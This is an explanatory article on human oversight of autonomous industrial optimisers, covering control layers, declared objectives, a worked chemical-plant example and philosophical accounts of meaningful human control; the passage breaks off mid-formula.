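# Human oversight of autonomous industrial decision systems, and whether reviewing their stated objectives makes it meaningful

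## How industrial AI systems are told what to do

Human oversight of autonomous industrial decision systems means the arrangements by which people stay in charge of software that runs factories, power networks and other infrastructure. The software has a goal and some limits, and it works out for itself what to do, such as how hot to run a reactor, when to charge a battery or which order to make first. An *optimiser* is any system of this kind, whatever its technique. Its *declared objective* is the written statement of what it is meant to achieve.

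Automatic control is much older than AI. Process control began to develop as a discipline around 1920, when ammonia works, refineries and petrochemical plants had become too large to run with one operator at each valve (Skogestad, 2023, *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*). Early controllers held a temperature or a flow at a value that people chose. Optimisers now make some of those choices. People can review an optimiser's decisions one by one or review the objective that produces them, and it is an open question whether reviewing the objective amounts to control. The answer depends on where the optimiser sits in the plant, what its objective contains and how it uses that objective.

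### The layers of plant control

A hypothetical chemical plant has one reactor, which turns a liquid feed into a product and gives off heat. Its figures are round numbers, but its parts are ordinary.

The *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023), from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the control loop, the basic unit at the lowest level of an industrial system. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller calculates a correction from the measurement and a target value, called the *setpoint*, and an actuator such as a valve or a motor makes the correction. In the invented plant, one loop holds the reactor at 180 °C by opening and closing a cooling-water valve, and another holds the feed at 20 tonnes an hour. Each cycle of a loop takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. NIST notes that people may be unable to keep up reliably, which is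 a good part of the reason for automating these loops.

Setpoints have to come from somewhere. One layer up, *supervisory control* moves the setpoints of many loops together, because a change in one disturbs the others. Its best-known technique is *model predictive control*, or MPC. The controller uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of different sequences of moves, picks the best sequence, makes the first move, measures again and starts over. "Best" has a formula. For one measured quantity *y* with setpoint *y*<sub>s</sub> and one adjustable input *u*, the cost that Skogestad gives comes down to

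$$J=\sum_{k=0}^{N}\left[\,q\,(y_k-y_s)^2+r\,(\Delta u_k)^2\,\right]$$

Here *k* counts time steps up to the horizon *N*, Δ*u* is the change in the input from one step to the next, and *q* and *r* are weights. The controller tracks the setpoint more closely when *q* is large and changes the input more gently when *r* is large.

The next layer, plant-wide or *real-time optimisation*, looks for the setpoints that make the most money. The cost it minimises is the price of feed and energy minus the value of the product. This cost includes no setpoints, because the calculation produces them. Above this layer come scheduling (which batch runs when) and planning (how much of each product to make). *Hierarchical planning-scheduling-control* (2023) formulates this upper part of the stack as one nested problem. The plan minimises an economic cost. Beneath it are 12 scheduling problems, which each minimise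 the time needed to fulfil the plan, and beneath each schedule are 14 to 70 control problems, which minimise a mixture of energy cost and processing time. A plant therefore tends to have several objectives, and reviewing one of them leaves the rest unreviewed.

The layers run at different speeds. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should run four to ten times slower than the one below, so that the lower layer settles before a new setpoint arrives. A loop with a time constant of one minute closes 98.2 per cent of the gap to its setpoint in four minutes and 99.3 per cent in five. The optimiser in the invented plant resets two setpoints, reactor temperature and throughput, every five minutes, so it does the work of both the supervisory and economic layers.

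The *protective system* is equipment, separate from this stack, that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In chemical plants it is usually a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. NIST describes it as often independent of the control system, so that a control system failure does not disable it, though some newer designs let the two communicate. In the invented plant, it shuts off the feed and vents the reactor at 20 bar, whatever the optimiser is doing. It acts only on hazards that someone identified beforehand and turned into a threshold, and a plant can do a good deal of harm, or lose a good deal of money, without crossing one.

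### Steps and results

An instruction can specify the steps to take or the result to achieve. "When the tank is 80 per cent full, open valve 4" is *imperative*, because its author has already decided what the machine should do. "Keep the tank from overflowing at the lowest pumping cost" is *declarative*, because the machine has to work out how to do it.

Network engineers have had to draw this line carefully, because "intent" became a marketing term in their field before anyone had agreed what it meant. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia et al., 2022) defines intent in computer networks as operational goals and outcomes "defined in a declarative manner without specifying how to achieve or implement them". The document, usually called RFC 9315 after its number in the internet engineers' Request for Comments series, records the consensus of a research group and is not a standard.

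One of their examples of intent is an instruction to use the network as fully as possible, even if this causes delay and lost data, unless service has deteriorated by 20 per cent or more from its historical average. The instruction specifies what to increase, what may be sacrificed and how far, but not which cable should carry what. Rules, such as raising an alert when the load on a connection passes a threshold, do not count as intent, and neither do settings, such as giving a particular device an address.

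The change from rules to intent involves what Clemm and colleagues call a transfer of reasoning from the human to the system. With rules, the user has to foresee events and specify the response to each. If two rules conflict, the user or some logic outside the rules has to resolve the conflict, because the rules do not state their purpose. With intent, the user states the purpose and the system works out the response. A reviewer can tell from a rule what the system will do in the situation it lists, but not in any other. An objective also covers situations nobody listed, but the reviewer cannot tell from it what action the system will take.

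Most factory control is still rule-based. The typical device is the programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer that runs a fixed program. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers choose, wire, program and tune the controller on site for a largely unchanging task, then repeat some of those steps when the task changes. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, reserves the word "automaton" for such rule-driven systems. It defines an "autonomous system" as one that reasons towards an objective under conditions its designers could only partly predict.

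In a real plant, declarative and imperative instructions differ by degree. A setpoint such as "hold 180 °C" is already a small declarative instruction, since it leaves the valve position to the controller. Instructions at each higher layer leave more decisions to the system. The protective system, however, stays imperative because anybody can check a single threshold with a single response.

### What a declared objective contains

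Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026), in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, split an industrial intention into four elements: the goal, a general strategy for reaching it, the requirements that must hold, and the context in which the whole thing is valid. An optimiser that works with numbers needs a slightly different cut, into quantities, weights, constraints, a time horizon and conditions of validity. The invented plant's objective has all five. In words:

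> Over the next two hours, maximise income from the product minus feed costs, energy costs and a penalty for abrupt temperature changes, which strain the reactor. Keep the pressure at or below 18 bar, the temperature between 160 and 190 °C and the purity at or above 99 per cent. These instructions apply while both cooling pumps are running and the feed is of the usual grade. Otherwise, return to the low-pressure settings and call the operator.

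As a formula:

$$\max_{T,\,F}\ \sum_{k=1}^{24}\left[\frac{c_P P_k-c_F F_k-c_E E_k}{12}-w\,(T_k-T_{k-1})^2\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad p_k\le 18,\qquad 160\le T_k\le 190,\qquad x_k\ge 0.99$$

The optimiser chooses the temperature *T* and the throughput *F*, in tonnes of feed an hour, for each of 24 five-minute steps over two hours. The plant model then calculates the other quantities: product *P*, energy use *E*, pressure *p* and purity *x*. Dividing by 12 converts hourly sums to five-minute ones. Each *c* is a price. Product sells at 900 euros a tonne, feed costs 350 euros a tonne and energy costs 50 euros a megawatt-hour. Each tonne of product takes one tonne of feed and one megawatt-hour, which leaves 500 euros a tonne. The plant makes 20 tonnes an hour at 15 bar, well below the pressure limit, and 24 tonnes an hour at 17.8 bar, and the four extra tonnes are worth 2,000 euros an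 hour.

*Weights* determine how much of one thing the optimiser will give up for another. Three of the weights here are market prices. The fourth, *w*, is an engineer's estimate of what a jolt to the reactor costs, and changing it can change the optimiser's decision even when the wording of the objective stays the same. Suppose that moving from 15 to 17.8 bar takes four degrees of extra heat, each worth 500 euros an hour. The optimiser can make the move in one jump or in two steps of two degrees. Taking two steps loses 83 euros in earnings, because the reactor spends five minutes two degrees short. With *w* at 20, the penalty for jolting the reactor is 320 euros for the jump and 160 for the two steps. The two steps cost 243 euros in all, so the optimiser chooses them. With *w* at 5, the jump costs 80 euros and the two steps 123, so it chooses the jump.

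A *constraint* is a limit the optimiser must not cross, however large the gain, whereas it will accept a financial penalty if the gain is larger. Between 15 and 17.8 bar, each extra bar brings in about 714 euros an hour. If the plant's engineers had instead set a penalty of, for example, 500 euros an hour for each bar above 18, and the gain had continued at that rate, the optimiser would have exceeded 18 bar.

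An optimiser also tends to run a plant close to its constraints. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, calls a constraint *active* when it is most economical to operate exactly at the limit. Engineers leave a margin, the "back-off", for disturbances and faulty measurements, but they have good reason to keep it small because a larger margin costs money. In the invented plant the margin is 0.2 bar, and each further tenth of a bar would cost about 70 euros an hour. Running near the limit is therefore a normal result of the objective and does not in itself indicate a fault.

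Constraints can also conflict, so the objective needs to include a ranking. Skogestad gives the example of a cow barn with a single fan, where carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. On a very cold day no fan speed achieves both, because enough ventilation to clear the air makes the barn too cold. Skogestad puts air quality first and lets the temperature drop. In a second version, the barn has a heater that may be too small, and the ranking depends on how severe the conditions are. If the temperature falls to freezing, warmth takes priority over air quality until carbon dioxide reaches 3,000 parts per million, when air quality takes priority again.

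Goals in everyday language often lack such a ranking. *Intent-Driven Smart Manufacturing Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) translates operators' sentences into structured fields for goal, mode, trigger and action. Its example is an order to update a vehicle fleet's schedule within five seconds, at 99.9 per cent accuracy, with 99.99 per cent availability and using at most 65 per cent of the computer's processor and memory. The order does not specify which of these limits to relax when the processor is at 65 per cent and the five seconds are nearly up.

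The *time horizon* sets how far ahead consequences count. It can be very short. *Economic model predictive control of integrated energy systems* (2022) includes, for comparison, a controller that decides every five seconds and looks twelve steps, or one minute, ahead. The invented plant's horizon is longer, at two hours, but it still excludes damage that shows up next month.

*Conditions of validity* are the part people most easily leave out. Markaj and colleagues use the term "stale intent" for an objective that keeps running after the reason for it has gone, such as when a customer has cancelled the order. They also describe objectives that make sense individually but conflict with each other. In their demonstration, a production scheduler plans a batch that draws 92 per cent of peak electrical load from 14:00 to 16:00, while an energy manager is instructed to keep the load under 80 per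 cent from 13:00 to 17:00. Their software compares the two statements and reports the clash before either takes effect. They tested only one scenario on a simple simulated plant, which shows that the check is possible but gives little evidence of how many real clashes it would catch.

### Three ways of carrying an objective out

Industrial AI systems with the same stated objective can work quite differently. The difference that matters to a reviewer is what happens to the objective once the plant is running.

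An *explicit solver* computes its actions from the objective and a model of the plant each time it decides. MPC and real-time optimisation both work this way. The formula above would appear unchanged in the software, and if an engineer changed 18 bar to 17, the next calculation, at most five minutes later, would use 17. This approach is by far the most established of the three and raises the same question of oversight, though some people would hesitate to call it AI. According to Skogestad, MPC has been in industrial use since the 1970s and was common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s, but it spread to other process industries much more slowly than its supporters had expected. Most plants have no economic optimisation layer. Someone does that job by hand, or engineers build it into the way simpler controllers are connected. The undated lecture slides *Supervisory control*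 also describe real-time optimisation as rare and manual control as still common. In plants like these there may be no written objective to review.

A *learned policy* is a trained rule that maps situations to actions. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, generally in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward calculated from the declared objective. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. After training, the policy turns sensor readings directly into setpoints, and the objective is no longer used. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) points out that a learned policy can replace either of the upper layers, supplying setpoints in place of real-time optimisation or a control law in place of MPC.

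Learned controllers run some commercial equipment, but much of the published work still comes from test sites. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a deployment in the energy system of the ETA Research Factory, a testbed. Many of the difficulties it reports arise in setting up the problem, such as deciding how to weight the parts of the reward, how to handle delayed rewards and how far to rely on a simulation. It predicts further technical, organisational and economic obstacles in commercial factories.

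A *language-model agent* receives its goal in words and plans its own steps. In Xia's design, a fixed prompt defines the agent's role. The agent receives the task and the current state of the plant as text, and other software converts its written answer into commands. Xia still sees a need for people to step in when safety is at stake. In another arrangement, the language model does not control the running machinery. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote, checked and installed the control program for a small sorting station with a conveyor and a robot arm, and the program then ran the station with ordinary deterministic logic. An overseer there can inspect the program that translates the objective into actions, as well as the objective itself.

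Industrial use of AI agents based on foundation models is at an early stage. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications and classed 66 of them as laboratory prototypes or early validation. Eight reported anything close to operational use. The most frequent purpose was helping human users, with 71 mentions, compared with 23 for control. The review probably understates what companies are running at the end of 2026, because it covered publications rather than plants and its search closed in September 2025. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) still describe AI in industrial control as mostly an add-on to conventional systems.

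### Where people stand

A person working with an optimiser can have one of three roles. The first is to approve each action before the optimiser takes it. This suits decisions that are few and slow, such as a weekly production plan. In the invented plant, operators would have to review 288 proposals a day, or 96 in an eight-hour shift, and judge a temperature and a throughput for each before the next one arrived.

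In the second position, the optimiser acts without asking, while an operator watches the screens and can take over. Control rooms already work in much this way. Engineers often call this having a human "on the loop", whereas a human "in the loop" approves actions beforehand. Markaj and colleagues observe that integration engineers reconcile conflicting objectives when they design a plant, and that operators catch later drift by watching the process. They add that this unwritten safeguard disappears as autonomy takes the person out of the loop. Intervening can also cost money. An operator who distrusts the optimiser and holds the invented plant at 15 bar for an hour costs the company 2,000 euros, and may never learn whether the caution was necessary.

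Both positions are forms of *action review*, in which a person checks individual decisions or can veto them. The third position is *objective review*, in which a person approves and revises the declared objective and looks at the results, without judging individual decisions. In the invented plant, this person is the process engineer who signs off the 18-bar limit, the prices, the value of *w* and the conditions about pumps and feed, and who later reads how the plant has performed. Clemm and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for networks, in which the system decides how to meet the user's expectations, and reports and escalates what the user needs to know. They note that a first statement of intent usually has gaps and vague terms, so user and system may have to go back and forth before it is fit to use.

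A company can fill several positions at once, and most would. In the invented plant, operators watch around the clock and the process engineer reviews the objective every Monday. The optimiser makes 2,016 decisions between reviews, none of which needs human approval, though an operator can stop any of them.

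## What makes human control meaningful

An operator who can stop the optimiser and an engineer who approves its objective each have some control over the plant. Whether they have enough depends on what human control is for, and the fullest accounts of its purpose came from a debate about weapons.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The principle was that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and should therefore be morally responsible for them. It won wide support, but neither policymakers nor designers had a detailed account of what it required.

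*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a disagreement about when humans must exercise control over autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro and other critics of these weapons held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thought that commanders keep enough control if they follow sound targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they release the weapon. Industrial companies face much the same choice. Reviewing a system's actions is close to Asaro's position, and reviewing its stated objectives is close to Roorda's.

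### Tracking and tracing

Human control can fail to be meaningful in more than one way. A person may press a button whenever a light comes on, without the information or the options to do anything better. Or a person may have real influence over a machine but badly misjudge what it can do. To rule out both, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their account of control from the philosophy of free will.

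Their starting point is the theory of "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would lead the person to do so in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who cannot go out to help someone across the street does not meet this condition, because they recognise the reason to help but cannot act on it. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and manipulation. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they knowingly chose a random process.

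Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act. They therefore apply Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to the whole system of people, software and equipment, and call the adapted conditions *tracking* and *tracing*.

Tracking means that a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Similarly, a system tracks a reason only if a change in that reason, or in the facts that bear on it, would change the system's behavior. A system can produce good results without tracking the relevant reasons. One image classifier correctly distinguished wolves from huskies, but only by detecting snow,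 because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

An engineer could run such a test on a copy of the invented plant's software. If energy cost 600 euros a megawatt-hour instead of 50, the plant would lose 50 euros on each tonne of product, and the optimiser would cut throughput as far as its limits allowed. It therefore tracks the owner's interest in making money. But the objective has no term for noise, so the optimiser would not change any setpoints even if the cooling fans kept the neighbours awake every night.

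Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may have "legitimate moral reactions" towards them because of those effects and their own role. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. In a large organisation, the person responsible for the earlier choice may not be the one operating the system.

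One person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the programmers who built the plant model know it is unreliable when the feed is wet, but assume the plant's staff will deal with that. The staff know they are responsible, but believe the model is accurate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that nobody satisfies the condition, because the programmers have the understanding and the staff have the sense of responsibility. They stress that the purpose of tracing is to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not only to find someone to blame after one.

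The two conditions partly settle the argument about timing. People can be in control from a distance and well before the machine acts, so they need not approve each decision. But following an official procedure does not put them in control if they misjudge the machine. Reviewing objectives can therefore be meaningful control in principle, as long as the optimiser's behaviour follows the reviewers' reasons and at least one reviewer understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

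### Near and distant reasons

One action can have many reasons. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, to get home and to be rested for work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place such reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what a system does. Near, or "proximal", reasons are simple and immediate, such as the intention to brake. Distant, or "distal", reasons include plans, values and laws, and usually take effect through nearer ones. Only this order determines which reason is nearest, so a steering command is still the nearest reason for what a Mars rover does, even though the rover obeys it about 14 minutes late.

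A system can follow near reasons perfectly and still fail to follow distant ones. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal in time, but it failed to serve the driver's more distant intention to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find that the car failed to detect both the lorry and that the driver was in no state to take over, so it did not slow down and pull over when its warnings went unanswered.

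In the invented plant, the near reason is today's throughput of 24 tonnes an hour. The distant reason, and why the company runs the plant at all, is to supply customers at a profit for years. Running at 17.8 bar instead of 15 earns an extra 2,000 euros an hour, or 1.44 million euros over 30 days. Suppose the higher pressure wears out a part and forces a ten-day shutdown at the end of the month. The plant earns 10,000 euros an hour at 15 bar, so the shutdown costs 2.4 million euros. The company is then 960,000 euros worse off than if it had stayed at 15 bar, even though each of the optimiser's 8,640 decisions that month met the target.

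Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a rule for such conflicts, under which the system should respond to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their hypothetical example, a driver named John wants to drive past an accident. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and instructs him to help, because the legal duty to rescue takes priority over his plan to go home. Following a plan or a law takes more sophisticated software than obeying a pedal, so they conclude that more automation can mean more human control. In this case, though, the car preserves the legislature's control by taking control away from John. They accept that other policies could favour the driver and do not claim that their rule is the right one.

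The software does not have to understand any of these reasons. In their account, the "system" includes the people around the machine, so the plant would still track its distant reason if an engineer noticed the wear and lowered the pressure limit.

### What the system and the overseer need

Tracking and tracing describe a result, and an engineer cannot build to them directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore looked for properties that designers can work towards. The group, from several disciplines at Delft University of Technology, arrived at four by structured brainstorming:

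- The system has an explicit domain of situations in which it may operate, defined morally as well as technically, and the software stays inside it. The plant's objective already requires both cooling pumps and the usual feed. A moral condition might be that no maintenance crew is working beside the reactor.
- People and software have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. This fails if an operator thinks that the optimiser allows for a worn pump bearing when it registers only whether the pump is running.
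- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect what the software does with the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision knows this at the time, and anyone who later investigates an outcome can find the decisions that led to it.

The property about ability and authority builds on a rule from Flemisch and colleagues, who work on human-machine systems:

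$$\text{responsibility}\ \le\ \text{authority}\ \le\ \text{ability}$$

Nobody should be held responsible for more than they have the authority to decide, or be given authority over more than they can handle. A company can break this rule by adding a name to an organisation chart. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that requiring explicit links may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but they think the links are necessary to check that the condition is met.

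These properties belong to the whole arrangement of people and software, whereas Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the individual overseer. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) briefly explain each condition in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Causal power is the ability to influence the system in ways that matter for the overseer's goals. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the state of the system, the possible interventions and their consequences. Self-control is the ability to act autonomously and stay attentive. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, so an operator who sees a danger but does not care enough to act lacks them.

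An exhausted operator may have the right controls and displays and want to do the job well, but still lack self-control. Sterz and colleagues add that how much knowledge and power an overseer needs depends on the context. The engineer who reviews the objective on Mondays does not need second-by-second readings, but has to know how the plant behaves near 18 bar.

Power and knowledge are also the traditional conditions for moral responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These perceptions are directly relevant to tracing because an overseer who does not feel connected to the outcome is less likely to accept responsibility for it.

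### Oversight, control, accountability and explainability

People often use "oversight" interchangeably with related terms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition, partly in response to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It defines oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

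Oversight has to be "deliberate", so a colleague who happens to notice a strange reading does not count as an overseer. An organisation has to assign overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Gaube and colleagues also expect several people to share the work, in at least three layers. In *real-time* oversight, people watch the system as it runs and can halt, change or override single outputs. In *systemic* oversight, people use patterns over days or weeks to recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, or to change the task and the organisation around it. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

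In the invented plant, the operators provide real-time oversight and the process engineer's Monday review provides systemic oversight. An environmental officer who checks emissions against the site's permit could handle compliance. The layers depend on each other. An operator who sees the pressure creep up every night can lower it for the shift, but has to ask the engineer to change the objective. Each layer is a role, so one person may fill two of them.

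Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. When they wrote down who decides what in the hiring case, they found a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the responsibility to the other. This suggests that using the template can reveal gaps in a design on paper, but they did not measure whether it reduces harm.

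*Control* is wider than oversight in one respect and narrower in another. A well-written objective can keep an optimiser responsive to its owner's reasons for a while with nobody watching, which is control without oversight. If the environmental officer reads every report but can neither intervene nor make someone else intervene, the officer is only monitoring. Oversight in Gaube and colleagues' sense requires one of those powers, so this monitoring is not oversight, and it is certainly not control.

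*Accountability* means that somebody has to answer for an outcome. A company can assign it with one line in a job description, even to someone who could not have prevented the outcome. *Explainability* means that people can find out why a system did what it did. The optimiser might record a clear reason for each of its 2,016 decisions a week without anyone reading them. Gaube and colleagues note that even people who do read explanations may not understand the system well enough to intervene reliably.

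### Three cases in the plant

Suppose the engineer who wrote the plant's objective has left the company. The engineer chose 18 bar because the reactor's gaskets started to leak at 19, but did not record why. A year later the purchasing department switches to cheaper gaskets that leak at 17.5 bar. The optimiser keeps running at 17.8 bar, which its objective allows, and the protective system does nothing because the pressure is below 20 bar.

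Tracking has failed here. The limit was meant to prevent leaks, and the optimiser's behaviour has not changed even though the facts relevant to preventing them have. Tracing is harder to judge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a person from the system's "design history", and the former engineer understood the limit and took responsibility for it, so the condition holds on a literal reading. But its purpose is to ensure that someone can step in before harm occurs, and the engineer, who no longer works at the plant, cannot. The engineer's successor can step in, but does not know what the limit was for.

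The successor may still be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say pilots should check before take-off that the aircraft will let them do their duty, or rely on others who have checked it. A pilot who skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for the collision because of that earlier failure. By the same argument, an engineer who takes over an objective should ask why each limit is there, and whoever designs the system should make it possible to find out, which in the plant would have taken only one sentence about gaskets next to the number 18.

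In another version of the plant, the engineer is still there but the operator has only a stop button and no model of the process, on screen or in mind. The operator can stop the plant, which costs 12,000 euros an hour at full output, but cannot tell when stopping is worth that cost. A pressure of 17 bar and rising may mean that a pump is failing or that the optimiser is moving to its usual operating point. The operator has *nominal control*, which a person holds by role, rule or button. *Effective control* requires that the person can notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time. The operator has causal power but little epistemic access, and more authority than ability. If the company also holds the operator responsible for leaks, all three terms of Flemisch's rule are in the wrong order.

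The remaining case is the optimiser that follows the owner's reasons and ignores everybody else's. Suppose the owner knows that the fans disturb the neighbours and that the maintenance crew has to work in extreme heat when the reactor runs at full output, and decides that neither matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military parallel in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain an advantage. They regard both tracking and tracing as satisfied, because the weapon did what the commander wanted and the commander is plainly guilty. In their view, control is necessary for a system to be good, but not sufficient.

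The case looks different, however, if the site's permit limits noise at night. The legislators and officials behind the permit also have reasons, which are more distant than the owner's, and the optimiser does not respond to them. The owner then controls the optimiser but the public authority does not, and whether that counts as meaningful human control depends on whose reasons are relevant.

### Too vague to use?

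Critics have called the phrase "meaningful human control" vague from the start. Liu and Xu report that it still has no universally accepted definition or place in international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also mention criticism that it ignores the context in which people operate a system and gives designers no concrete guidance.

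One reply is that control comes in degrees. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the required level of control to vary, so that a care robot should respond more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. A company can therefore compare two designs for the same plant, but it can't tell whether the better one is good enough, because none of these authors gives a threshold. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the boundaries of the moral domain will stay blurred, so they want people, not the software, to decide when to depart from it.

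*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a more concrete proposal, *anticipatory oversight*, for AI agents that plan and carry out many steps on their own. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Over a week, most of the meetings the agent declines are with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal is wrong, but the leader, who cares about supervising students, would reject the pattern. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, and reviewing general statistics afterwards would be too coarse to protect what the leader cares about.

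Baum and colleagues want the person in charge, whom they call the principal, to set out a "normative agenda" before the agent acts. It states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the considerations that should guide it in cases the rules do not cover, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. The principal then inspects what the agent has done, identifies what the agenda omitted, and revises it. In the terms used above, the agenda is a way to make a system track distant reasons. It does not replace intervention during operation, because it specifies when the agent must call for a person.

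A declared objective resembles such an agenda but usually contains less. The invented plant's objective has a purpose, boundaries and a condition for calling the operator, but no considerations. The formula gives 18 bar but doesn't mention the gaskets. Baum and colleagues would count this as a fault, because they require that people can express an agenda as reasons, with room for exceptions, and not only as rules or an optimisation target. They also require that the principal can check the agent's behaviour against the agenda, and that revisions reliably reach the running system in time for the next inspection.

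Their account also specifies what the principal owes when something goes wrong. Suppose that the engineer recorded the reason for the limit, checked the new gaskets and reviewed the plant every week, but one gasket leaks because of a defect nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that the engineer has nothing to answer for, because the engineer had no opportunity at that moment to respond to the danger. Baum and colleagues, following earlier work by Kiener, reply that the engineer had an opportunity beforehand, when deciding what precautions to take against leaks in general. The engineer therefore owes the people affected an explanation, even though blame may be inappropriate. If the software failed to apply the limit, its supplier also owes them an explanation, and neither party's duty reduces the other's. This closes the gap in accountability only in the sense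 that somebody must answer, and doesn't settle who pays for the damage.

### Whose reasons, and must they be good ones?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track. They require only that the reasons be human and relevant, and accept that people who agree on the definition may disagree about a particular machine. The scale of near and distant reasons orders these reasons but does not determine which ones the system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave that choice to policymakers and expect reasonable people to differ.

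Baum and colleagues answer that a principal's role brings obligations with it. The research leader owes supervision to students and confidentiality to colleagues, whether or not anyone has put this in the agent's instructions. In the plant, the process engineer's role includes duties to the employer, to the maintenance crew and under the site's permit, and all of these belong in the objective. This answer works well for the crew, but for the neighbours only as far as the permit or the engineer's professional duties protect them. Baum and colleagues say that people affected by a system should be able to challenge it, but that the standing and resources to do so have to come from institutions outside their framework.

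In a related objection, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that meaningful control requires a system to track *normative* reasons. These are the considerations that count for or against an action, whether or not anyone is moved by them. On this view, an optimiser that serves an owner indifferent to such reasons is not under meaningful control, even if it does exactly what the owner wants.

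Veluwenkamp then points out that according to many versions of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, a good reason is a reason for everybody. If sparing the neighbours' sleep is a reason for the owner, the engineer and a passing stranger alike, the plant's response to it does not show which of them is in control or responsible, so tracking would not do what it was introduced to do. Baum and colleagues again appeal to roles, replying that the agenda contains the reasons that apply to this principal because of this principal's position, so it is clear whose reasons they are. They acknowledge that this reply limits their account to cases with such a principal.

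Baum and colleagues consider a single human principal, and leave out cases in which the principal is an institution or several people share the decisions. This limit matters a good deal for industrial plants, since even the small invented plant has an owner, a process engineer, a purchasing department and several shifts of operators, any of whom can change what the objective means in practice. Their account also requires more than a signature, and they warn that agendas, inspection records and revision trails can become theatre, giving the appearance of control while the system does what it would have done anyway. They think their requirements make such theatre easier to recognise but do not prevent it. They also judge that present AI agents do not fully meet those requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do.

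## Why control on paper fails in the control room

Oversight can exist in name only even when everyone acts in good faith. A conscientious operator may have a stop button, a screen and a written duty to intervene, but still have little real control. Their actual control depends on what they can do between the first sign of a fault and the damage.

### From a warning sign to a response

The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act in time. Failure at any step undoes the rest. With the last two steps taken together, the chance of success is

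$$P=P(\text{notice})\times P(\text{understand}\mid\text{notice})\times P(\text{decide and act in time}\mid\text{understand})$$

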